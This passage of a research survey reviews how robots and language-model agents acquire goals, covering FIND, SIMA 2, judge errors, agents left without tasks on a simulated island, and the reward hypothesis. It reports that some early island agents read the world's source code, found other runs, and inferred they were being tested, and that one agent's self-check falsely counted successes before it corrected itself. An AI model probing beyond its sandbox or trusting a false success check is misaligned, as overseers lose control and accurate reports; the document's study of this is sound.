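If the red apple is at x = 0.3, its placing drive is 0.2. Moving the apple to 0.45 lowers the drive to 0.05, and it is zero from the middle of the table onwards. The weights increase because the system gives later steps a higher priority.

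These formulas leave out part of the purpose. The placing drives depend only on x, so an apple held in the air above the correct side counts as placed. Suppose both apples are on their correct sides, but the green one is still in the gripper. Only the drive for having the red apple in hand is then above zero. If the robot lets go and the gripper reads 0, the drive for having the green apple in hand rises from 0 to at least 1. A robot that minimised the weighted total would therefore never let go of the green apple, though one that pursued one mission at a time could avoid this. An expert had accepted this list of missions as valid, so such flaws are easy to miss.

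### Testing the translation

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each, they wrote 15 vague requests like those a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They ran the requests with and without pictures, and with and without dialogue with the user.

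The researchers used a separate language program to score how similar each restated purpose was in meaning to a detailed description they had written, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Dialogue raised the scores to high and stable values for all three purposes, with or without a picture. Pictures improved the final score mainly when there was no dialogue, but they also shortened the dialogue from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. Without a picture, some dialogues took up to 11 rounds.

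A similarity score is a rough test, since two descriptions can be nearly identical except that one has "left" where the other has "right". The expert's check of the missions and drives is more informative. Dialogue produced valid missions much more often, but the drives for the stacking task failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute these failures to ambiguities that remained in the restated purposes. With a clear purpose, repeated runs gave essentially the same valid drives, whereas an ambiguous one often gave different drives each time. They suggest that the robot could ask the user more questions when repeated runs give different drives.

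They then gave the robot a fourth purpose, which was to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently settled on a solution of three or four steps, close to the minimum and far fewer than would be expected of a robot that explored only for novelty. This shows that the whole chain from words to action can work, but the robot test did not include the stacking task, where the translation had failed most often.

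### Finding the steps in between

A drive for sorted fruit signals when the robot has succeeded but doesn't specify the steps to get there. Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Generation of Sub-Goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots*, studied how the same robot architecture could build a chain of subgoals. Their robot had to pick up a fruit, weigh it on a scale, and put it in one basket if the scale accepted it and in another if not. It had eight ready-made actions, including pressing a button, which was useless for the task.

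For each action that has led to a goal, the robot learns to recognise the situations in which that action works. For example, putting a fruit in the "accepted" basket works when it has just passed the check on the scale. The robot then builds its chain in two ways.

The robot can work backwards from the last step. Once it reliably recognises the situations in which that step works, it makes reaching them a new goal. It then learns which situations lead to those, and so on.

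The robot can also reuse older goals. It had earlier seen the scale switch on and set itself the goal of making that happen again. This goal overlaps with the situations the robot now needs, since a fruit has to be on the active scale before the robot can accept or reject it. The program detects the overlap and links the two, so the older goal becomes active whenever the robot needs to sort fruit. A subgoal always gets less activation than the goal it serves, which lets the robot skip steps it does not need.

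The comparison used a simulator, with ten runs of 750 trials for each method. By the end, robots that used both methods sorted a fruit in about 5 steps, while those that only worked backwards needed about 11. A third group, which received a reward for every helpful action, needed about 4. The robots that used both methods therefore came close to the third group's result, although they were rewarded only for the final result of their actions.

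The robots that only worked backwards got worse around trial 375. By then they had mastered switching on the scale, and the program had dropped that goal because they had nothing left to learn from it. They had no link between the scale and sorting fruit, so nothing kept the goal active. A goal that a robot sets out of curiosity can therefore help with a task by accident and then be dropped while the robot still needs it for the task.

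### Choosing what to explore

A purpose can also guide practice before anyone has chosen a task. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, gave a simulated arm spoken purposes such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A vision program listed the objects on the table, and a language model picked out the ones relevant to the purpose. The arm then started practising near one of them. Its reward had three equal parts: one for experiences it could not yet predict well, one for having its hand within 15 cm of a relevant object, and one for lifting such an object by at least 5 cm.

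The experimenters then tested the arm on 24 goals it had not been given during practice. Each goal was a picture of an arm posture or of a cube that the arm had to reach, push or put in a box. The arm did much better than two methods without a purpose when the cubes were the colour specified in its purpose. It also learned to put these cubes in boxes, which the other methods had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cubes. Most conditions had only three training runs, and the experimenters had to write their own version of one rival method because its code was not available.

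It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the purpose. The arm was also rewarded for lifting, which is most of what putting a cube in a box requires. A fairer test would compare it with an arm that gets the same rewards for randomly chosen objects.

### FIND: practising what goes badly

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a physical robot arm choose among tasks it could already partly do. The arm worked at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its eight tasks formed four pairs in which each task undid the other, such as opening and closing the drawer.

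Robots that learn by trial and error usually need a person to put everything back after each attempt. Fang and colleagues' system, FIND, uses whatever scene the last attempt left behind:

1. A vision-language model examines a picture of the table, and the system works out which tasks are feasible. If the mug is already on the tree, for example, the robot cannot practise hanging it there.
2. The system picks one of the feasible tasks, favouring those with a low recent success rate.
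3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The vision-language model compares pictures from before and after the attempt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A picture of a closed drawer proves little unless an earlier one shows it open.
5. The system uses this result as the reward and adds it to the record for that task, which covers the last 20 attempts.

If p is the recent success rate of a task, its weight is

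w = max(ε, 1 − p)

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps a mastered task from disappearing altogether, so the robot can notice if it gets worse. The chance of picking a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all feasible tasks. Suppose there are three tasks and ε is below 0.1:

| Task | Success rate | Weight | Chance if all are feasible | Chance if the mug is already on the tree |
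|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7% | 17% |
| Stack the cubes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 83% |
| Hang up the mug | 0.2 | 0.8 | 57% | 0% |

When all three tasks are feasible, their weights add up to 1.4, so the robot hangs up the mug in 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of its attempts. If the mug is already hanging, the remaining weights add up to 0.6, so the robot practises stacking in 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of its attempts.

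This rule favours tasks the robot fails at, whereas Oudeyer and colleagues' robot dog favoured those it was getting better at. If someone added an impossible task to the table above, its success rate would stay at 0 and its weight at 1, so the robot would spend 1/2.4, or 42%, of its attempts on it without improving. A robot guided by learning progress would soon give up on such a task. FIND avoids this problem because its designers chose tasks that the robot could sometimes do already.

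The robot got its basic skills from π0.5, the model that Zhang and colleagues studied, which was trained further on 50 demonstrations of each task. FIND then left that model unchanged and trained a small second network to make limited corrections to the robot's movements. The robot used a correction only when its estimate of future reward was clearly higher with the correction than without.

### What the robot gained in practice

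People judged the robot's success separately from the system's own assessments. The robot's average success rate across the eight tasks and five training runs rose from 55% before practice to 71.9% at the end. Each run had 20 test attempts per task, so the final figure is based on 800 attempts. When Fang and colleagues removed either the rule for choosing tasks or the check on corrections, the robot improved much less.

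In one six-hour session, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 the objects were hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The robot had learned from few examples of such situations, so it was bad at getting out of them.

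During practice, a vision-language model (GPT-5.6 Terra) judged whether the robot had succeeded, so no person had to. In a separate check on 100 pairs of pictures, the model agreed with people every time, and four other models agreed in 95 to 98 cases. With only 100 pairs tested, its error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 14 wrong verdicts in a session of 456 attempts. GPT-5.6 Terra was less reliable at finding feasible tasks, with an accuracy of 96%.

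FIND's designers wrote the list of eight tasks in advance, along with the rules about which scenes allow which tasks, so FIND did not acquire any new goals. The robot's experience determined how often it practised each task and how well it performed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on tasks that leave the table ready for another task, and they hope later versions will discover new things to practise.

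### SIMA 2: a model that sets the tasks

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) let a foundation model propose the tasks as well. A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad range of data, and the team used Google's Gemini. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini that the team trained to play video games. It receives images of the screen and an instruction, and it responds with keyboard presses and mouse movements. The extra training was necessary because two ordinary Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of the team's game tasks.

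SIMA 2 can practise in a game it has never played. One Gemini model looks at the current scene and sets a task that the agent can probably do. SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model then watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences in a small set of videos. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts and the cycle repeats. The task setter can also use the scores to pick tasks that the agent is bad at, as FIND does, but it isn't limited to a list.

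The team tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that SIMA 2 had not previously trained on. To measure improvement, they first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task and had a higher average than people with hours of experience in the game.

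The team then let the task setter choose the tasks and told it to focus on skills that help a player advance. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, but it learned to use it after the task setter made it practise. The team tested the resulting agent with their own instructions. It got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The other experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates realistic-looking worlds as the agent moves through them. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most test tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

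### When the judge is wrong

The same kind of judge that supplied the reward also scored the fixed set of ASKA tasks. Practice will push these scores up whether the judge is right or wrong, so they are weak evidence that the agent does what the instructions ask. The comparison with people is especially doubtful because the judge deducts points for unnecessary actions, and a person who wanders a little before picking the berries may score lower than an agent trained to avoid this. The shelter is better evidence because it is a definite event in the game.

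A judge may be good enough because recognising a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't yet stack blocks can still see that a tower has fallen. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, use this argument to propose that a robot judge itself with the visual part of its own vision-language-action model. Each attempt would earn more reward the more closely its final image resembled the final images of successful demonstrations. Their arm put a cube in a container in 28 of 50 attempts, but they have not yet trained it with this reward.

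The main danger is that the judge counts a near miss as success. A cube held just above a container can look almost the same as a cube inside it. If the judge accepts both, and holding the cube there is easier than releasing it cleanly, the robot will learn to hold it. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is then wrong, so the better the robot learns, the more reliably it will pursue the wrong goal.

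In a system like FIND, the judge's mistakes would also affect what the robot practises. Suppose the robot really hangs up the mug in 20% of its attempts and leaves it leaning against the tree in another 50%. If the judge counts both as success, the recorded rate is 0.7, and the task's weight is 0.3 instead of 0.8. With the other two tasks from the earlier example, the mug's share of the practice falls from 57% to 33%. The robot is rewarded for leaning the mug and gets fewer chances to learn to hang it.

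Schaffer and colleagues plan to guard against this by plotting the robot's own scores alongside success as judged by people. If the scores rise but real success doesn't, the judge needs correcting. Fang and colleagues made this comparison, and the two measures ended close together, at 70.4% when the model judged and 71.9% when people did. They could check thoroughly because there were only eight tasks. When a task setter keeps inventing tasks, people can check only a sample, and the judge's worst mistakes may be on tasks they didn't check.

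## A language-model agent left on an island without a task

SIMA 2 practised with one model setting its tasks and another scoring its attempts. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used neither in *Is this machine playing?*. Their team at MIT put thirteen copies of Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. Claude Code is a coding assistant, a language model that can type commands on a computer and read the results. Each copy, which the researchers called Eko, had a body to control but no task, score or success condition.

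An autotelic agent normally has a built-in rule for picking goals and a reward for reaching them, but Eko had neither. Cloos and colleagues regard the agent in Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool's *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) as the closest to theirs in design, but its designers prompted it to generate its own tasks, while Eko's instructions included no request for a task or a goal.

### The island and the memory files

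The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point, the Spire, was too high to reach by jumping from the platform next to it. The agent's observations were text only. Each one listed the name, position, size, orientation, shape and colour of every object, along with the result of the last action, such as "PlaceFailed:Occupied". The agent acted by typing one of six commands: MoveTo, Jump, Stop, Pickup, Place and Throw. The designers also added a rule, without telling the agents, that a hard enough impact from the rock makes new cubes appear.

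Every hour followed the same pattern:

1. A control program sent the message "Begin".
2. The agent read its files and then did what it chose. Whenever it stopped, the program sent a message asking it to continue "doing whatever you want to do".
3. Five minutes before the end of the hour, the program told the agent to update its memory files.
4. The program cleared the conversation and put the island back as it was at the start. Only the agent's files survived.

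The agent had two memory files. It could add to the first, a log of events, but not rewrite it. It could revise the second, which held techniques and beliefs. At the start of each hour, the program loaded the whole second file and a one-line summary of each logged event into the agent's instructions. Another file, SOUL.md, described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The agent was not supposed to change this file.

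### How agent 9 reached the Spire

In its first hour, agent 9 set itself the goal of reaching the Spire, tried and failed. It had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. In the second hour it tried placing the rock again at a greater height, and this time the rock stayed. The agent wrote that the rock "might be the key to reaching the Spire after all".

The agent carried the rock up to the Summit, the platform beside the Spire, climbed onto the rock and jumped, but fell short. It then added two cubes. It needed both because, according to the measurements in its notes, a jump raised its feet by about 6.67 units and the top of the Spire was at 20.

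| Standing on | Height of feet | Height at top of jump |
|---|---|---|
| The Summit | 10 | 16.67 |
| The rock | 12.1 | 18.77 |
| The rock and one cube | 12.85 | 19.52 |
| The rock and two cubes | 13.6 | 20.27 |

The agent kept the same final goal throughout. Correcting the false belief gave it a reason to try again and a new subgoal of getting the rock onto the Summit. It then wrote down the route in ten steps, including which side to approach each platform from.

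In the third hour, agent 9 noticed that throwing the rock produced cubes, and it threw the rock several more times to make sure. In the fourth hour, it decided to spell its name on the ground, which took 31 cubes. The island had only 12, and the reset had removed any made in the previous hour, so the agent had to throw the rock again to make the rest. It is hard to tell whether the discovery suggested this goal or only made it possible.

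An hour later, the agent was testing how far it could throw the ring when the ring went into the ocean, where objects stay until the next reset. The agent changed its plans, deciding to do something "achievable and meaningful" instead, and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial to the ring.

When the ring was back, agent 9 used it as a basketball hoop. It later tried to put the ring around its own body, but the program does not let the agent place an object where it is standing. After a fall, the agent reappears at the island's centre, so it put the ring there and walked off the edge to reappear inside it.

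In hour 13 the agent found that a block thrown mid-jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground. It climbed to the Summit to try the same throw there and set what it called an altitude record. In its notes it also predicted how high a block would go from the top of the Spire, and marked the prediction as untested. From hour 15 on, it mostly laid out patterns on the ground, a different one each hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations.

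### Changing the test for success

Eko had to supply its own test of whether it had reached a goal, and in one case agent 10's test was wrong. The agent's goal was to juggle two blocks by throwing them straight up and catching them, and it wrote a program to do this and count the catches. After ten apparent successes in a row, it declared the problem solved and built a "Juggler's Monument".

The agent then ran the program for 50 cycles and counted 50 successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realised the count could not be right. After the first cycle, its program had been picking up each block within about 80 milliseconds of releasing it, before the block was out of reach.

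The agent withdrew the record and added a pause between cycles. A pause of 1.4 seconds was too short, but with a pause of 2.4 seconds the agent completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It rewrote the recipe in its notes and explained the mistake in its log.

Agent 10 earned no reward for counted catches, so it lost nothing by correcting the program. But it accepted the first false result without question, and it might never have found the error if the longer test had not finished impossibly fast.

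Other agents settled for different outcomes when their first choice failed. Agent 1 aimed to put the ring on top of the Spire, but the ring was too wide. It then tried the Summit, where the Spire was in the way, and left the ring on a lower platform. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes an agent whose tower collapsed. The agent arranged three of the fallen blocks into what it called "Hubris" instead of rebuilding the tower.

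### Thirteen different histories

To compare the agents, the researchers watched replays and listed activities in five categories: building, ground patterns, sports, climbing and experiments. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 divide each hour's transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and label each stretch by activity, with additional labels for working on files and resting. In a second analysis, they used the same model to identify which activities and techniques each agent had recorded in its final memory files.

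All thirteen agents started with the same island and files, but their histories differed widely. Eight reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Three of them built a column of cubes against it, and the other five used the rock as a step. Only four built a tower of ten or more blocks.

Agent 12 never stood on a raised platform. In its notes, it labelled as "verified" the claim that a jump lifts the body by only about 0.02 metres, and it concluded that "Climbing is a dead end". The other twelve agents all recorded that they could get onto platforms by jumping and moving at the same time. Agent 12 spent most of its time drawing with the twelve cubes and the ring. At the start of an hour, it would review a list of what it had already made, then choose something missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

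The belief about jumping in the agent's note ruled out every goal that required climbing. It also discouraged the agent from making the attempts that would have shown the belief to be false. Agent 9 corrected a similar false belief only because it tried to place the rock again.

Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with the same description of a curious character. Both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a ground pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their files. Because these agents used different coding assistants (Codex and Kimi Code) as well as different models, the effects of the two can't be separated.

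In another analysis, a language model searched the runs for episodes of play, such as following an invented rule or treating an object as something else. It found about 38 episodes per agent in the thirteen Claude runs (495 in total), 15 in the five GPT-5.5 runs (75 in total) and 22 in the five Kimi runs (112 in total).

### Four tasks with and without experience

The researchers next tested whether the agents had learned anything useful. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen new ones, which ran on the same model but had empty memory files. Each agent had one hour on a fresh island for each of four tasks.

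| Task | Experienced agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores overall, and every agent managed more than 4 |

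Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent needs the rock to build more. One new agent discovered the rock's use during the test. It built two towers, concluded that it had reached the maximum, and went looking for something interesting to do. It carried the rock down from a platform and noticed an extra cube beside it. The agent then threw the rock on purpose, collected the new cubes and went back to building towers.

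To test whether the memory files caused the better scores, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files. They ran the edited and unedited versions five times each on all four tasks.

| Agent | What the researchers deleted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock to make cubes | The number of five-block towers fell from six to two |
| 7 | The false belief that placing blocks is an unreliable way to stack them | The tallest tower got taller |
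| 1 | Throwing a block during a jump | The time needed to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, but the agent got more objects onto the Spire |

Agent 2's scores on the other three tasks did not change, which suggests that the deletion removed only one skill. Agent 1 probably did better at the second task because, without its throwing technique, it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

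Five runs per version is a small sample. If a deletion had no effect, all 252 ways of dividing ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. In only two of these is every result from one version above every result from the other, so even a perfect separation has a probability of 2/252, or about 0.8%. With twelve comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about 0.6 would be expected to pass by chance. The changes are still convincing because they are large and occur mostly on the task where one would expect them. As Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, the runs repeat tests on three selected sets of notes and are not independent histories.

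### Goals in text and in weights

In the maze experiments, training left old goals in the agent's network. Eko's weights never changed, so after the hour ended, anything an agent had learned on the island could only be in its files.

The same applies to a goal that an agent returned to in a later hour, unless the model happened to think of it again. Agent 10 began hour 22 with two-block juggling recorded in its memory as an unsolved challenge, and resumed work on it. Agent 12's list of finished drawings worked as a rule for choosing the next one. Most goals did not last into a later hour. Of the 682 play episodes in the Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi runs, 520 began and ended within a single hour.

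The files cannot explain why so many agents tried to climb the Spire, since all of them started with no notes about the island. That tendency must come from the model's earlier training, the instructions or the island itself. The differences between Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents suggest that training matters a good deal. The weights therefore seem to incline an agent towards certain kinds of goal, and the text preserves the particular goals it has formed.

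This division is an inference, because the researchers deleted techniques and a belief but never a goal. They could test it by deleting agent 10's entries about juggling and checking whether it returned to juggling anyway.

A person can read and edit a goal written in text, whereas Mini and colleagues had to search inside a network for signs of one. But an agent may be wrong in what it writes about itself, as agent 10 was in its log until it found its mistake.

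### Told to be curious

In the main runs, the instructions described Eko as curious and easily bored, so it might have explored only because of those instructions. To test this, the researchers ran five more Claude agents without SOUL.md and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference from the main runs in the range of activities.

That result weakens the objection, but some prompting remained. The memory templates still prompted the agent to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which makes it less surprising that the agent ran experiments. The program also still sent a message whenever the agent stopped.

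The hourly resets, in which a program cleared the agent's conversation, may matter too. The researchers found that without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. Even with them, some agents answered several messages in a row with only a full stop, which the labelling model counted as resting. Cloos and colleagues conclude that Eko "did not simply wait", but this depended on the resets. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve.

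The island limited what the agents could pursue. In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the world's source code or found other runs and interacted with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began to write notes about what it was testing.

### Goals learned from human writing

Basketball, bowling, memorials and constellations are human inventions, and Opus 4.7 had learned about them from human writing. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), an earlier study of language-model agents without a task, also found patterns that recurred across runs and differed between model families. The paper suggests that these patterns probably reflect training data and model design.

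Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents were in an unfamiliar world and learned things there that improved their later performance. Agent 1's investigation of throwing supports this claim. A block it threw upwards during a jump reached a height of 32.24, compared with 19.55 from a standing throw. The agent guessed that the block picked up some of the agent's own speed, and predicted that a throw on the way down would not go as high as a standing throw. When it tried this, the block reached 16.27. The program does add 35% of the body's velocity to the block, though the agent never worked out the figure.

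Six of the thirteen agents discovered this effect, which the researchers had not known about. The researchers later traced it to GPT-5.5, which had added the rule without being asked when it wrote the island's code. The agents could not see the code, so they had to find the effect by experiment.

The reply is more persuasive about techniques than about goals. Agent 1 could not have learned from human writing how high a block would go on this island, but it could easily have taken the idea of a memorial to a lost ring from there. The agents themselves chose when to pursue such an idea and how to carry it out with twelve cubes.

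Speaking to Czech Television for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos contrasts Eko's thirty hours of experience with the thousands of years that reinforcement-learning agents may need. The comparison leaves out what the model had learned from human writing before it reached the island.

### Labels, play and a missing comparison

Much of the evidence about what the agents did comes from a language model's reading of their transcripts. In the main runs, Opus 4.7 labelled the behaviour of agents that also ran on Opus 4.7, and it might accept their descriptions of themselves too readily. The researchers told it to classify what an agent did, not its wider motives. Recorded positions independently confirm which agents reached the Spire and that agent 12 never stood on a platform, but there is no independent check on whether an agent was playing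 or deliberately resting.

The researchers define play by behaviour and make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed anything. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports the reaction of Eunice Yiu, who studies cognition at the University of California's Berkeley campus. The work impressed her, but in comments to MIT Technology Review she asked for further evidence about which cognitive functions lay behind the behaviour. She thought the models might be playing but that the paper did not show it. *Без задания и награды* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that its value depends on whether another team can reproduce it.

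Cloos told ČT24 that the later tests give causal evidence that Eko's play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play. The deletions show that particular notes caused particular improvements, but not that the agents learned more because they chose their own goals, since the comparison group had no experience of the island. Testing that would require a third group of agents that spent the same thirty hours on the island doing tasks chosen by someone else.

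## What has to be specified in advance and what can be learned

The agents on the island started without a task, but people had chosen their model, their six actions and the island itself. People fixed something in advance in all eight cases, and most of the machines then came to pursue things nobody had specified.

| Case | What the designer fixed | What the agent learned to pursue | What could revise it |
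|---|---|---|---|
| Robots without a stored goal | The can-collecting arm's responses; the values of the corridor agent's interactions | Arm: nothing. Corridor agent: routines such as touching before moving | Arm: rewiring. Corridor agent: new experience, though the values stayed the same |
| Simulated animals | Set points, metabolism and the formula for the drive | Particular foods at particular times | Each meal, through the animal's internal state |
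| Arm rewarded for salient sights | The reward, and the number of dimensions in the goal space | Bringing its hand to the object | Movement of the object; more training |
| Robots guided by learning progress | The motive, the sensors and the possible actions | Biting and bashing toys, or reaching chosen positions | Mastery, or a lack of progress |
| Agents that practise their own goals | Usually the kind of goal and the rule for choosing one | Many goals of that kind, including new combinations | New images or sentences, and changes in the agent's success |
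| Maze agents | The reward and the training mazes | Places, shapes and colours that had gone with reward | Further training, if the old goal cost reward |
| Robots told a purpose | The pretrained models, and often the list of tasks | Subgoals, and skill at the tasks | A new instruction, or a change in success rate |
| Island agents | The pretrained model, the instructions and the island | Climbing, juggling, drawing and other projects | Their own results and notes |

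In most rows, the designer fixed how outcomes were valued, and experience determined which outcomes the agent pursued. The robot dog always sought learning progress, but this led it to bite at one time and bash at another. Experience rarely changed how outcomes were valued, and changing that usually required editing the program.

There are exceptions. Connell's arm learned nothing. The maze agents had a correct reward but still learned to pursue other goals, so specifying the reward does not determine which goal an agent learns. The island agents had no reward at all. They made up their own tests for success and sometimes corrected them, as agent 10 did with its juggling. However, the weights that made them favour some goals over others never changed.

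In reinforcement learning, designers usually specify a goal in advance by writing a reward. For this to work, some reward must express the goal, the designer must write that reward correctly, and the agent must learn the goal from it. These requirements are easy to confuse. In CoinRun, for example, the designers correctly wrote a reward that expressed the goal, but the agents learned something else.

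### The reward hypothesis

The strongest claim for rewards is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004), that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows which goals this is true of.

They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. The reward may depend only on the agent's latest observation and action, which makes it a "Markov" reward. They proved that a reward of this kind matches the preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

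- Completeness: for any two histories or lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
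- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Together, these conditions guarantee that each history can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher average utility. A designer could then set the reward for each step to the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward might require remembering the entire history.

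The fifth condition removes the need for this memory. If t is the first step and h is everything after it, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying this formula step after step with the same γ gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted return that the cup robot learned to increase.

### A task that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

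Suppose a robot visits a bedroom and then a study. It can switch the lamp in each room on or off, and its owner wants exactly one lamp on. The robot can tell which room it is in, but it keeps no record of what it did in the other room. The designer tries a reward of 3 for on and 1 for off in the bedroom, and 2 for on and 5 for off in the study.

| Bedroom lamp | Study lamp | Total reward | Acceptable? |
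|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 3 + 5 = 8 | Yes |
| Off | On | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| On | On | 3 + 2 = 5 | No |
| Off | Off | 1 + 5 = 6 | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to 11, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal for any choice of rewards, because each pair of outcomes uses all four numbers once. The acceptable outcomes therefore cannot both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the study's two numbers equally in both pairs.

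This goal breaks the condition of temporal indifference. The owner prefers the study lamp on if the bedroom lamp is off, and off if the bedroom lamp is on. The condition allows an earlier step to weaken a preference but not to reverse it.

The task becomes easy if the robot remembers what it did in the bedroom, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 in the study whenever the two lamps differ. Bowling and colleagues point out that later work resolved the counterexample this way, by giving the agent a richer state. The difficulty therefore comes from how the task describes the robot's situation, and a single-number reward is enough once that description includes the bedroom lamp.

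Suppose the owner instead wants at least one lamp on. A reward of 1 for each lit lamp scores every acceptable outcome higher than darkness, but it also scores two lit lamps higher than one. If all the acceptable outcomes must score the same, then on and off must earn equal rewards in each room, so darkness scores the same as everything else.

To see how often this problem arises, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever there is one. In nearly all the settings, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward. The problem was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies are unlike most tasks that people want done, so these results don't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

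### One reward or several

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis and proposed that maximising a reward is enough to account for intelligence. They argued that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that an agent often has several objectives and should receive a separate reward for each.

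A weighted combination can miss a good compromise, though. Suppose a self-driving taxi can drive in three ways:

| Driving style | Safety score | Punctuality score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |

With weights of one half each, moderate driving has a weighted total of 4 and the other two styles have 5. Shifting the weights raises the total for one of those two styles and leaves moderate driving at 4. So no weighting selects moderate driving, even if the taxi's operator wants neither of the separate scores to fall below 3.

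This objection applies only to weighted sums. The designer could give a single reward at the end of the trip, equal to the lower of the two scores. Moderate driving would earn 4 and the other styles 0. The taxi would have to keep track of both scores during the trip, much as the lamp robot has to remember the bedroom.

Strict priorities are harder to express. Suppose a taxi must always put safety first, and punctuality matters only when choosing between equally safe trips. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering. It breaks the continuity condition, because no chance of a crash, however small, is worth an earlier arrival. But a taxi that followed this rule would probably never make a trip. Most people who say safety comes first may mean that it has a very high weight.

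Limits on an average cause a different problem. For example, a delivery robot might have to make as many deliveries as it can while causing no more than one scratch a day on average.

| Plan | Average deliveries | Average scratches | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 2 | No |
| Half the days A, half the days off | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half the days B, half the days off | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |

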